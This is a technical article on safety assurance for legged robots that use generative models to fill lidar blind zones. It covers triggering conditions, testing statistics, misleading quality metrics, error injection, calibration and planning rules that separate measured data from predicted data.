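The random seed can decide whether SceneSense draws floor or a hole, but it isn't part of the scenario, so it fits the standard's definition of a triggering condition poorly. It still affects how to interpret a test result. If the model draws false floor in 30% of its samples at some spot, ten independent samples will all look correct about 3% of the time. A tester therefore has to run each scenario many times and record the seeds.

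A coverage gap is another internal weakness that training data can leave in the model. Moustafa and colleagues describe it as a kind of scene that is too rare in the training data compared with the operational design domain. They separate uncertainty that more data can reduce (epistemic) from uncertainty inherent in the data (aleatoric). Uncertainty about a stairwell that leaves no trace in the readings is aleatoric.

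A gap in training coverage is present on every run, so it is better to treat it as part of the functional insufficiency than as a triggering condition. Analysts can use the gap to decide where to look for triggering conditions, although they may find none. For example, the robot in *REASAN* was trained with obstacles at least half a metre high but still avoided one that was 0.34 metres high.

### Known and unknown scenarios

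ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| Area | Kind of scenario | Example for the blind-zone robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Start-up in a carpeted corridor with no drop nearby |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Start-up beside an open stairwell |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Start-up beside a lifted floor panel, if nobody on the team has thought of that |
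| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | Start-up on an unusual floor covering that the model happens to fill in correctly |

*Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, a report from the automotive standards association ASAM, states that developers need proof that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones.

Analysts move a scenario from area 3 to area 2 by discovering it. To move it to area 1, they have to make it safe, for instance by adding a sensor or changing the planner. They can also exclude the scenario from the operational design domain, perhaps by requiring operators to start the robot on a marked spot where someone has checked the floor, but this only works if operators follow the rule.

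A hidden condition can be much easier to discover than to fix. Adding "open stairwell" to a list of hazards doesn't change the robot's map. A scenario is "known" if the developers know about it, but the robot may still have no way to recognise it when it occurs.

### How analysts look for conditions

A guided checklist is the simplest method. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes starting with the operational design domain, identifying triggering conditions within it, and turning them into scenarios and then test cases. For a car, the list might cover weather, time of day and distance to pedestrians. For a completion model, it should also cover each region the model fills in and what else could be there without changing the readings. A checklist takes little effort, but it includes only the conditions its writer thinks of.

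System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) works backwards from accidents. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then check whether each command in the diagram could be dangerous if the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time.

For the robot, one such command is "step onto this patch", which is dangerous if the patch has no floor. The analysts then look for reasons the planner might issue it anyway. They would find that the map showed a predicted floor and that the lidar had never measured the patch. This reveals the planner's reliance on completed data, which a checklist of surroundings could easily miss. According to Hodge and colleagues, STPA can generate very many scenarios, only a small portion of which are rare edge cases.

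Scenario search relies largely on a simulator to find failures. Random search tries many layouts and may find them by chance. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the layouts that came closest to causing a failure, alters them slightly and tries again. Search suits hidden conditions because the simulator contains the true scene, so software can score each layout by how much the completed floor differs from the true one along the robot's route. But search can vary only what its designers included, so it can't find failures caused by a removed floor panel if the simulated building has no removable panels.

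Language models can draw on a wider range of ideas because they have learned from text about building sites, loading docks and maintenance work. A developer can ask in ordinary language for difficult scenarios, then use a program to turn the answers into simulator layouts.

### A test of generated scenarios

Hodge and colleagues tried this in October 2026 with a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles in the right order around a circular room without hitting obstacles. Its seven-beam lidar did not cover the rear, and it had learned to navigate by trial and error over 15 million training scenarios.

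One language model proposed layouts and a different one criticised them, both running on a laptop. After a revision, the simulator ran each layout 50 times because the robot's choices were partly random. The software then prompted for similar layouts if the robot finished the task in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions, or visited under 75% of the tiles on average. Otherwise, it prompted for something new.

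The team compared 512 of the language models' layouts with 512 from each of two random generators, using 25,600 runs per method. The robot completed the task in 82.0% of runs on one random set and 79.6% on the other, whose layouts had at least five obstacles each. On the language models' layouts, it succeeded less often and collided with more obstacles.

The number of objects may explain part of this. The language models usually placed the maximum of ten obstacles and twenty tiles, and sometimes exceeded the obstacle limit. A random generator that always used the maximum of both would have been a fairer comparison. The language models also covered less of the room, often placing obstacles along eight main directions. Hodge and colleagues recommend using their method alongside random generation. Some revisions seem to have made hard layouts easy.

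To find triggering conditions, the team looked for common themes in the language model's descriptions of the worst layouts. They reported two links:

- Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point exposed a weakness in planning, and the robot got stuck or moved back and forth until time ran out.
- Tiles behind openings narrower than the robot forced it to reverse, which exposed the lack of a rear-facing lidar and led to collisions.

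Both explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't establish them as causes. In one layout with a dense cluster, the robot had 144 collisions and 2 timeouts over 50 runs. In a revised version, described as having fewer obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions but 15 timeouts. The cluster clearly mattered, but it is hard to say which of its features caused which failure. A better test would remove one feature at a time. The team also could not trace individual collisions, because the logs of the robot's actions were too large to keep.

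Under the team's formula, a whole layout is a triggering condition if the robot breaks a safety limit at any point while running it. This is a practical way to collect failures, but ISO's term refers to a specific condition within a scenario, which someone still has to find. The simulation had only stationary obstacles and no completion model. Adapting it to the blind-zone robot would mean simulating which areas the lidar misses, running the completion model on the data it does capture, and using the language models to vary what is in the missed areas.

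### Triggering conditions for the blind-zone robot

The table applies this analysis to five start-ups. The entries are predictions to test, not recorded accidents.

| Condition | What the model fills in | Planner's reaction | Hazard | Could the input reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open stairwell entirely inside the blind zone | Level floor | Routes the robot across | Robot falls onto someone below | No, if the readings match those from a corridor |
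| Stairs going down, with only part of the top edge measured | Floor that extends past the edge, or a smooth slope | Places a foot on or beyond the edge | Robot tumbles onto someone on the stairs | Partly, from the measured edge or a handrail |
| Worker lying on the floor below the lidar's view | Empty floor | Steps where the worker is | Robot treads on or falls onto the worker | Not in the lidar map, but a suitably aimed camera might show the worker |
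| Glass door across a corridor, with the floor near it unmeasured | Continuous floor up to and beyond the glass | Routes the robot through the door | Robot breaks the glass and injures someone | Not reliably in the lidar map, but a camera might show the frame |
| Stacked boxes hide most of a loading bay, including its edge | Floor that varies between samples | Accepts whatever floor survives in the merged map | Robot drops onto someone beside the bay | The large gap shows, but the edge does not |

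Evidence from other robots supports the concern about stair edges. *Omnidirectional Humanoid Locomotion on Stairs via Unsafe Stepping Penalty* reports that a network trained to minimise height errors uniformly across a map tends to smooth out sharp steps. *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025) describes a network that fills in ground hidden by a robot's own legs. Its errors were largest when the developers removed the part that identifies edges. Unlike SceneSense, both networks give a single answer, so SceneSense may fail differently at the same edge.

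To turn a row into a test, the developer has to add an operating situation, such as the robot's starting position, its destination and the people nearby. A useful test would compare two start-ups from the same position, one with the stairwell open and one with it boarded over. A tether can catch the robot if it steps over the edge. If the two lidar maps differ no more than maps from repeated start-ups with the boards in place, the test provides no evidence that a detector using those maps could recognise the stairwell.

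## How much testing would show that the remaining risk is acceptable?

Testing a tethered robot beside one open stairwell can show that a hazard is real. To decide whether the robot is safe enough to use, an assessor also needs an acceptance criterion, which states how much risk may remain. The criterion can be an absolute limit, such as fewer than one fall onto a person per million hours of operation, or a comparison with a risk people already accept.

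*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calls such a comparison "no worse than the existing system" and finds versions of it in transport safety and US medical device regulation. The amount of risk it allows depends heavily on which existing system the developer picks. Without a completion model, the four-legged robot never steps onto predicted floor, so adding the model cannot reduce the risk from that hazard. A comparison with a heavy cart that a person pushes might allow far more risk.

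### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call it the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided the sample is larger than 30.

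The hallway test of SceneSense had only eight runs per configuration, so the bound on its failure rate needs the exact formula. No failures in eight runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. (Achey and colleagues mention ten runs in their text, which would lower the bound to 26%.) The ordinary planner failed once in eight runs. A robot with that true failure rate would still get through eight runs without a failure about a third of the time, so the test is weak evidence that completion made the robot more reliable.

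None of the hallway runs tested the risk of falls. The floor was apparently sound throughout, so the robot could not have stepped into a hole that the model had shown as floor. The one failure was a robot that got stuck.

### A million hours

For a robot that runs continuously, hours replace trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate after T hours without a failure is about 3/T. The upper limit for SIL 2 and PL d is one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing that a robot stays below that limit takes about 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one robot or 125 days of continuous running for 1,000 robots. Showing that it meets the strict end of the same level, one failure in ten million hours, would take those 1,000 robots nearly three and a half years.

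Self-driving cars have the same problem. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that it would take 275 million failure-free miles to show that the cars match a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

A developer who plans for exactly 3 million hours is also likely to need more. Even a robot that fails half as often as the criterion allows has only a 22% chance of completing them without a failure. After one failure, the same claim needs about 4.7 million hours in total, and after two it needs 6.3 million. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends fixing in advance both the chance of passing a system that is too dangerous and the chance of rejecting one that is good enough. It also warns that collecting enough labelled test data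 usually takes a long time, and suggests adding simulated tests.

The test can be shorter if other evidence already covers most of what the robot does. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers software that may fail at most once in a billion runs. Testing alone would take about 3 billion runs without a failure. If a mathematical proof covers all but a small share w of the runs, testers can sample from that share only, and need about 3w billion runs without a failure.

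Suppose engineers could establish by other means that the robot is safe on measured floor, and that one step in 1,000 lands on predicted floor. Showing that at most one step in a million is bad would then take about 3,000 clean steps on predicted floor, instead of 3 million on any floor. Those 3,000 steps would have to be a fair sample of the predicted floor that the robot will meet in service, and such a sample is hard to get.

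### What carries over from hardware rates

The hourly failure rates in machinery standards were meant for hardware that fails at random. A relay wears out at about the same rate in an office and a warehouse if temperature and load are similar, so a manufacturer can test it on a bench and apply the result elsewhere. But a completion model's success rate changes with the building, as the construction site full of open shafts showed.

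The usual arithmetic for redundancy also doesn't apply to two copies of SceneSense working from the same readings, because they don't fail independently. That arithmetic multiplies the failure rates of independent parts, so if two independent relays each fail to open once in 1,000 demands, both fail together once in a million.

The target failure rate does carry over. If society accepts a certain frequency of dangerous failure from a braking function, it is reasonable to ask the same of a function that decides where a robot may step, whatever the cause of the failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also note that the IEC's functional safety standard encourages evidence from statistical testing and past operation, so such evidence would not be new to a machinery assessor.

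Tests for start-up failures probably have to be counted in start-ups rather than hours, because most of the danger at start-up arises once per start-up, however long the robot then walks. If a robot starts four times in 24 hours and may fail once in a million hours, it may fail once in about 167,000 start-ups. Showing this takes 500,000 start-ups without a failure, which ten robots could complete in about 70 days at two minutes each. But the test would show very little if all 500,000 start-ups took place in the same corridor.

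### Linked trials, rare scenes and new software

The rule of three assumes that each trial is drawn independently from the conditions of use. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews reasons why software failures come in clusters. A system can enter a region of inputs that it handles badly and stay there for a while, or a first failure can corrupt its internal state and make the next one more likely.

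For the walking robot, trials in the same building are the most obvious example of trials that are not independent. Suppose 1,000 robots complete 3 million hours in 20 buildings without a fall. If the danger depends mainly on the layout of the building, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 3 million. At 95% confidence, the result is still consistent with up to 14% of similar buildings containing a spot where the robot would fall.

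Salako and Zhao found that assuming trials are independent is sometimes harmless but can make a claim look more cautious than it is. In some of their scenarios, a system with no failures deserved less confidence than one with a few, because strongly dependent trials also tend to produce no failures. They warn that if an assessor starts with too little confidence in the system, good test results may eventually lower it further.

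Rare scenes are a bigger problem. Suppose that one start-up in 10,000 has a hidden drop on the robot's route, and the model draws floor over it every time. A team that tests 3,000 random start-ups has a 74% chance of never encountering such a drop. The team's upper bound on the failure rate, one in 1,000 start-ups, would be correct. But if the company sold 1,000 robots that each start four times a day, one of them would step into a drop about every two and a half days.

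When testing produces no failures, the naive estimate of the failure rate, failures divided by trials, is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a warning from reliability engineering that this estimate is no basis for cautious decisions. It adds that anyone monitoring many possible failures at once must account for how many there are. If a developer tests 50 kinds of hidden hazard separately, sees no failures and wants 95% confidence that all 50 bounds hold together, a simple correction raises each bound from 3/n to about 6.9/n.

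According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), test results support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software. A developer who retrains a completion model every month could never finish a 125-day test on any one version.

Discarding all the old evidence may be too strict. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only beliefs they can defend, then calculates the lowest confidence compatible with those beliefs and the test results. In the paper's example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, and 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 scenarios in either season.

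With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the lowest defensible confidence that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in 1,000 is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%. About 120 more summer scenarios would have raised it as much, and each further winter scenario would have added less. The software stayed the same throughout, and the researchers leave updates to future work. After a completion model is retrained, the belief that nothing got worse would be hard to defend, because retraining can add triggering conditions as well as remove them.

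### Scores that improve while the danger stays

Developers rarely report failure rates for completion models. They report quality scores, which are easy to compute, but a model with a better score can be less safe.

Average depth error can favour a model that misses a hazard. In an example with invented numbers, a floor map has 10,000 patches, 20 of which cover a hole 3 metres deep. Model A is off by 2 centimetres everywhere, so it still shows the hole. Model B is off by 1 centimetre on the ordinary floor but shows floor where the hole is, an error of 3 metres on those 20 patches. Model B's average error is about 1.6 centimetres, which is lower than Model A's 2 centimetres.

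| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ordinary floor | 2 cm | 1 cm |
| Error at the hole | 2 cm | 300 cm |
| Average error | 2.0 cm | 1.6 cm |
| Shows the hole | Yes | No |

Model B wins the comparison, and the robot that uses it falls in.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) has a different weakness. It compares whole sets of maps and ignores which map belongs to which room, so giving every room another room's map would not change the score. The score would also barely change if one map in a set of 1,000 showed a stairwell as carpet.

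Achey and colleagues also used a related score, the kernel inception distance (KID). Maps completed at the frontier scored almost the same on it as those completed near the robot, although individual predictions at the frontier varied far more. According to the team, KID is less sensitive to outliers, so unreasonable predictions probably have little effect on it. That may be an advantage when comparing image generators, but a safety engineer is looking for the outliers. The frontier maps had the largest improvement in FID, yet they were the ones with which the robot failed to finish exploring.

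Visual realism is no better a guide, because an output that wrongly shows smooth carpet across a stairwell will usually look more convincing than an accurate one that shows a ragged hole with a few stray points at its edge.

### Counting the errors that hurt people

More useful metrics would count specific errors, and only in the regions that the model filled in. Measured regions are easy to get right, so including them lowers the error rate. If 41% of a map is measured and correct, a model that is wrong in 10% of the rest will have an error rate of only about 6% over the whole map.

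| Measure | What testers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed drops | Drops that the map shows as floor | All drops in completed regions |
| Missed obstacles | People or objects that the map leaves out | All people and objects in completed regions |
| Steps onto false floor | Planned steps onto predicted floor that does not exist | All planned steps onto predicted floor |
| Needless refusals | Start-ups at which a false drop or obstacle blocks the robot | Start-ups with a safe route |

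The first two counts describe the model and the third describes the robot, since the planner may never use a false patch. The last one matters because a model that draws holes everywhere would miss almost no drops. Voxels are a poor unit for these counts because hundreds can be wrong together at a single stairwell. Counting drops, people or start-ups avoids most of this problem.

Staged tests make the first measure practical to estimate. If testers place the robot beside 60 different hidden drops and the map shows every one, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 5%. If no more than one start-up in 500 has such a drop on its route, the robot should step into one at most once in 10,000 start-ups. This estimate is only as reliable as the one-in-500 figure, which has to come from a survey of real buildings. If the drops leave no trace in the readings, the map would probably miss one in the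 first few trials, which would end the test.

Some of the data could come from ordinary operation. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how assessors can use later observations to judge an earlier decision. The walking robot's lidar often measures a patch from further away after the robot has crossed it, so software could compare each stored prediction with the later measurement. If the robot avoided a patch, there may be no later measurement, and somebody would have to inspect the patch.

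Salako and Muhammad are mainly concerned with records that count failures without giving their type. They consider a monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by interrupting a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. Until a failure occurs, it makes no difference whether the assessor can tell the two types apart. After a single failure, an assessor who knows only the total can regain confidence if enough correct decisions follow. But if the assessor knows the type and can't rule out that a good monitor would practically never fail that way, no number of further correct decisions will restore confidence.

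So the less detailed record leads to the more optimistic conclusion, even though both assessors reason as cautiously as their information allows. A developer who groups needless refusals and missed drops together as "map errors" risks the same false optimism. An assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each type of failure does regain confidence after a finite number of decisions without a failure.

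### Putting errors in on purpose

Simulation can show how the rest of the robot behaves when its map is wrong. Testers can insert an error between perception and planning instead of waiting for the model to make one.

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (version dated November 2026) reports 18,356 simulated crossings of one intersection without traffic lights. In each run, a self-driving car had to find a gap between five vehicles with right of way. In 9,661 runs, the researchers switched on a module that could insert one of six kinds of false perception. The other 8,695 runs were the baseline. About one in 100 of these ended in a collision, and the average minimum distance to another vehicle was 8.62 metres.

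| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to baseline | Reduction in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 times | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.9 times | 1.85 m |
| Positions rotated by an angle | 2.5 times | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.2 times | 1.60 m |
| Delayed information | 1.8 times | 1.11 m |
| Distances stretched or shrunk | 1.5 times (not statistically significant) | 1.52 m |

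Removing information was more dangerous than adding it, which is consistent with the concern about completion models that erase a hole or a person. But which errors are more dangerous depends on the layout. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by seven, while no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Hiding the third vehicle, or adding a phantom in its place, lowered the odds.

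The distance results should be interpreted more cautiously than the collision results. For the errors that the study calls permanent, the software decided once per run whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. The average probability was about 18%, so about 82% of those runs should have contained no error. If the error-free runs had matched the baseline, the average minimum distance across all the permanent-error runs would have been at least about 7.05 metres, even if the distance in every other run had been zero. The reported average was 6.89 metres, so something else must have differed between these runs and the baseline runs. The collision odds are closer to what one would expect. They did not change significantly when the probability was 1% or 5%, and they rose to 8.5 times the baseline odds when it was 50%.

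The six errors were also fairly crude. A perception-error model is meant to produce realistic errors by learning from a real detector's mistakes and imitating them. In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) trained a generative model of this kind on the errors that three camera-based detectors made in recorded city traffic. They then searched its plausible errors for ones that would make a learned planner choose a path into another road user.

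For one detector, the planned path led to a collision in 3.36% of scenes with the model's most typical errors. The search raised this to 6.20%, or to 4.47% when it had to stay closer to typical errors. The errors that caused collisions were no larger on average than the detector's real ones, and some were smaller. A small error about a vehicle that affected the plan could make the planner brake or accelerate at the wrong time. This is another reason not to rely on average error.

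A search for the worst plausible error shows that a weakness exists, but not how often it will matter, because the search picks errors for the harm they do. The collisions also occurred only in paths planned three seconds ahead, which no car drove.

*A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* (Fei, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) starts from triggering conditions instead. Its model, built at Volvo Cars and two partner organisations, calculates how fog, rain and darkness reduce the contrast of a camera image. If contrast falls below about three times the noise, the simulated camera tends to stop detecting the vehicle ahead. The simulated car reacts to these errors, which changes what happens next.

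Lost detections in darkness barely affected the car's braking. In fog and rain, its speed hardly changed, but its acceleration became jerky. When one vehicle pulled out from behind another and the model merged the two into one wide object, the car braked unnecessarily. The team chose the physical relationships from engineering knowledge and has not yet calibrated them with real sensor data, so the simulation shows which errors the control software can tolerate but not how likely those errors are.

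For the four-legged robot, testers could insert patches of false floor of various sizes along its route to find how large a patch has to be before the planner chooses a foothold on it. They would have to put the patches over actual drops, because a completion model's false floor is by definition where the floor is missing. Randomly placed patches would mostly land on sound floor, where they do no harm.

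### When 99% sure is correct

If no practical amount of testing can show that the model is reliable enough, perhaps the robot could act only on predictions to which the model gives a high probability. That requires the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, 99% of the patches to which it gives a 99% chance of floor do have floor.

Testers can check the predicted probabilities by grouping patches that were given the same one. Out of 1,000 patches marked "99% floor", about 990 should be floor. Testers should check the merged map as well as the model, because merging can turn a 30% chance of a hole into one of less than 1%, as in the earlier example with 30 samples.

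Calibration is useful, but it only describes groups of predictions. The ten patches without floor may all be open stairwells. In the example where floor is 999 times as likely as a stairwell, a model that always outputs "99.9% floor" is perfectly calibrated, even though it gives that output beside every stairwell.

Conformal prediction puts a margin around each prediction and guarantees how often the truth will lie within it. Suppose testers take the robot to 19 rooms and record each room's largest error in predicted floor height. Sorted by size, the first 17 errors are 3 centimetres or less, the next is 4 centimetres, and the last, from a room with an open stairwell, is 300 centimetres.

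If the robot enters a new room from the same mix as the others, its error there is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that this error is no larger than the 18th recorded error is therefore at least 18 in 20. The robot can attach a margin of 4 centimetres to its predictions with a 90% guarantee, no matter how accurate the network is.

The guarantee is an average over rooms. If one room in 20 has an open stairwell, the margin can be wrong in every one of those rooms and still hold in more than 90% of rooms overall. Raising the target to 95% is a poor fix, because the margin then has to cover the 19th error and grows from 4 centimetres to 3 metres. A guarantee that fails in only one room in a million would need about a million calibration rooms, which brings back the problem of the test hours.

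Testers could calibrate separately on stairwell rooms so that the guarantee holds there too, with a margin of about 3 metres. But where a stairwell and a corridor give the same readings, the robot would have to apply that margin in both, and a conservative planner would not move the robot when the floor height is that uncertain.

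## How can a robot use completed data without depending on it for safety?

A robot can use a prediction to choose where to head but still require a measurement before it goes there. *RAPTOR* (2020), a paper on fast drone flight, describes two older ways of handling space that no sensor has measured. Optimistic planners treat it as free, which makes the drone more likely to reach its goal but can't guarantee safety. Conservative planners allow motion only through space that a sensor has found to be free, so the drone moves cautiously. A planner that accepts a completion model's output as fact is also optimistic and can't guarantee safety, although the model's guesses are better than assuming all unmeasured space is free.

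### How much speed depends on the prediction

A moving robot covers some distance before it reacts to a hazard and more while it brakes. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, its stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

Suppose a robot needs 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s². If the measured free space ends 0.8 metres ahead, the robot can travel at about 1.05 m/s and still stop in time. If it also relies on completed free space out to 3 metres, it can travel at about 2.6 m/s. A 20-metre corridor then takes about 8 seconds instead of 19.

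The robot can travel at up to 1.05 m/s without a safety argument about the completion model. Going faster requires one, because the robot can't recover from a false prediction at the higher speed. It covers 1.3 metres during its reaction time alone, so it would leave the measured space before the brakes engaged. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) discusses such "inevitable collision states", in which a robot has not yet hit anything but can no longer avoid a collision. A safety check therefore has to include the robot's braking limits as well as its distance from the nearest obstacle.

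In *High-Speed Robot Navigation using Predicted Occupancy Maps*, Katyal, Polevoy and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit on a small robotic car. They limited its depth camera to 3 metres and used a generative network to extend the map beyond that range.

| Top speed | Map | Runs that reached the goal without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s | Measured only | 5 of 5 |
| 4 m/s | Measured only | 1 of 5 |
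| 4 m/s | With predictions | 3 of 5 |
| 4 m/s | With predictions, after retraining on the test environment | 4 of 5 |

The control software limited deceleration to 2.5 m/s², so braking from 4 m/s took at least 3.2 metres, which is more than the camera's range. Prediction helped, but at that speed the car could not rely on stopping in time for an obstacle it had just detected.

### Keeping measured and completed data apart

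The better requirement for the blind-zone robot depends on a map that records which patches a sensor has measured and when. A simple way to keep that record is with two maps, one built only from sensor readings and one that holds the model's output. Two maps take more memory and need a planner that can read both, so the model would no longer be the drop-in addition that Achey and colleagues wanted.

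An early version of SceneSense kept predictions somewhat separate from sensor readings by inserting each prediction into the map temporarily and removing it when the next one was ready. Achey and colleagues explain that they replaced this method because it couldn't maintain a coherent map over time. With two maps, the software could merge predictions with one another without changing the sensor readings.

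*Stochastic Occupancy Grid Map Prediction in Dynamic Scenes* (2022) describes a wheeled robot whose model generated eight forecasts of the surroundings 0.6 seconds ahead. The planner used the average of the eight as one layer and their spread as another. It penalized routes through predicted obstacles but ruled out only routes through measured ones. The robot used these layers for forecasts, but they could also hold completed data.

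Labels showing which map cells were measured have to come from the sensor's own record. Wirges, Stiller and Hartenbach (2018), in *Evidential Occupancy Grid Map Augmentation using Deep Learning*, trained networks to give each cell one score for "occupied" and another for "free", with the remainder counting as uncertainty. A cell without evidence can then score zero for both, instead of getting a misleading 50% probability of being occupied. But the network predicts the uncertainty too, so a confident score doesn't mean that a sensor measured the cell.

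Labels can also fail to reach the controller. The humanoid in *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* passes only a finished height map to its walking controller. Without a label for each height, the controller can't treat a filled-in height more cautiously than a measured one.

### Why "add obstacles only" fails

A robot can let completed data add obstacles to its map but never remove them. This works fairly well for a wheeled robot on a floor known to be sound. A phantom obstacle causes a needless stop, and if the model misses an obstacle, the robot is no worse off than it was without the model.

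The rule fails for the four-legged robot because its map represents both floor and obstacles as occupied voxels. If the model generates floor over an open stairwell, it has only added occupied voxels, which the rule allows, but the robot can then step into the hole.

A better rule concerns motion. The robot may make a move only if the measured data alone permit it, and completed data may then forbid the move but never permit one. In symbols:

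allowed moves = P(measured) ∩ P(measured + completed)

Here P is the set of moves that the planner would permit with a given map, and ∩ keeps only the moves in both sets. Every move in the result is therefore in P(measured), so an error in the completed data can't add a move that the planner would reject using the measured map alone.

| Model's prediction | "Add obstacles only" | Permitted-motion rule |
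|---|---|---|
| Floor on an unmeasured patch | The robot may step there | The robot waits until a sensor has measured floor there |
| A drop just beyond the measured floor | Ignored, because a drop is not an added obstacle | The robot may slow down or keep away |
| A person behind a cabinet | The robot may slow down or keep away | The robot may slow down or keep away |

The measured data permit the walking robot to take a step if a sensor has found floor at the foothold and free space for the body, and the robot could still stop safely afterwards on measured floor. *Action-Aware Pro-Active Safe Exploration for Mobile Robot Mapping* (2025) treats measured free space as a "safe under-approximation" of the real free space, meaning that all space measured as free is in fact free. The planner then shrinks the measured free space by the robot's radius and a safety clearance.

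This containment can fail if the readings are wrong, as they can be with glass, or if something, such as a person, moves into the space afterwards. *Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain* (2025) describes another failure, in which dried leaves had filled the space under the edge of a step and the software classified the edge as safe to step on. The permitted-motion rule stops the completion model from adding dangers of this kind, but it can't correct the measurements.

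False predictions can still disrupt the robot. Katyal and colleagues found that small phantom artefacts made their car's planner change course abruptly or fail to find any path, so they had to filter the artefacts out. A developer should therefore ensure that completed data can't prevent the robot from stopping safely, and should limit how sharply the robot may swerve for a predicted obstacle.

### Looking before moving

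Under the permitted-motion rule, completed data can still guide the search for a route. *UNSEEN* (2026) describes a planner that computes a path to the goal and then cuts it off at the boundary between known and unknown space. The robot follows the part in known space and measures more of its surroundings before it continues.

A robot can also choose its next viewpoint to measure whatever is blocking the route. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, developed such a planner for a drone with a forward-facing sensor. The drone can't tilt freely to look upward, so it may have to fly somewhere else to inspect the space above it. The planner works as follows:

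1. It plans a route to the goal, treating unknown space as passable.
2. It finds the first point on the route where the drone's body, plus a safety margin, would enter unmeasured space.
3. It looks for a position from which the sensor could measure that space.
4. It sends the drone there through measured free space, takes the measurement and plans again.

If the drone can't reach the new position through measured space, the planner treats that position as a new goal and repeats the process. SCOPE does not need a completion model, but one could improve the route in the first step. A bad prediction would then send the drone on a detour.

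SCOPE reached the goal in all 100 simulated tasks. In 20 of them, the drone had to fly up through an opening 1.5 metres wide. A competing planner that also stayed in measured space, but did not look specifically for what was blocking the route, succeeded once. Another succeeded 18 times but entered an average of 257 voxels where the drone's safety margin overlapped an obstacle or unmeasured space. So a robot that stays in measured space doesn't have to get stuck, provided it can move to a useful viewpoint.

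Looking first takes time and distance. In a simulated four-storey building, SCOPE's paths averaged 136 to 153 metres. The only competitor that reached any of the goals averaged 108 metres and succeeded in 11 of 20 tasks. Frequent stops also slowed the drone. Preparing the next viewpoint in advance let it keep moving and cut the average time from 276 to 219 seconds.

Yuan and colleagues call the measured space "certified", but they mean only that the software has found it to be free. Their guarantee applies to the planned path, but other software then smooths that path into a curve the drone can fly. The curve can cut a corner through unmeasured space unless a final check rejects it. A developer who adopts the permitted-motion rule should apply it to the motion the motors will carry out.

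The walking robot has a harder problem at start-up. If its lidar is 0.9 metres above the floor and its lowest beam points 17 degrees below horizontal, the nearest floor it can measure is about 2.9 metres away. Tilting the robot forward by 20 degrees reduces that distance to about 1.2 metres, which is still several steps away.

The robot could cross the remaining gap by testing each foothold, shifting its weight onto a foot only after a force sensor had registered support. With 30-centimetre steps, it would need about four of these after tilting, compared with ten without tilting. This would be slow, and a light touch might not reveal a loose panel.

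A sensor aimed at the floor would be quicker, but might not remove the need for completion. The humanoid in *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion* has a depth camera under its body but still needs a network to fill in the ground its legs hide.

### A separate way to stop

An independent safety channel has its own sensor, logic and connection to the brakes, and never receives completed data. On the warehouse robot, a safety-rated scanner could still stop the drive if the completion model erased a person from the map. The required performance level then applies to the scanner's channel, so the developer doesn't have to show that the completion model meets it.

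This works only if the channel can detect the hazard. A scanner that sweeps horizontally at shin height can detect a leg but not a missing floor. To detect a stairwell, the robot would need a sensor that points down at the floor ahead and stops the robot if the distance reading is too long or missing. Dark or shiny floors might then cause needless stops.

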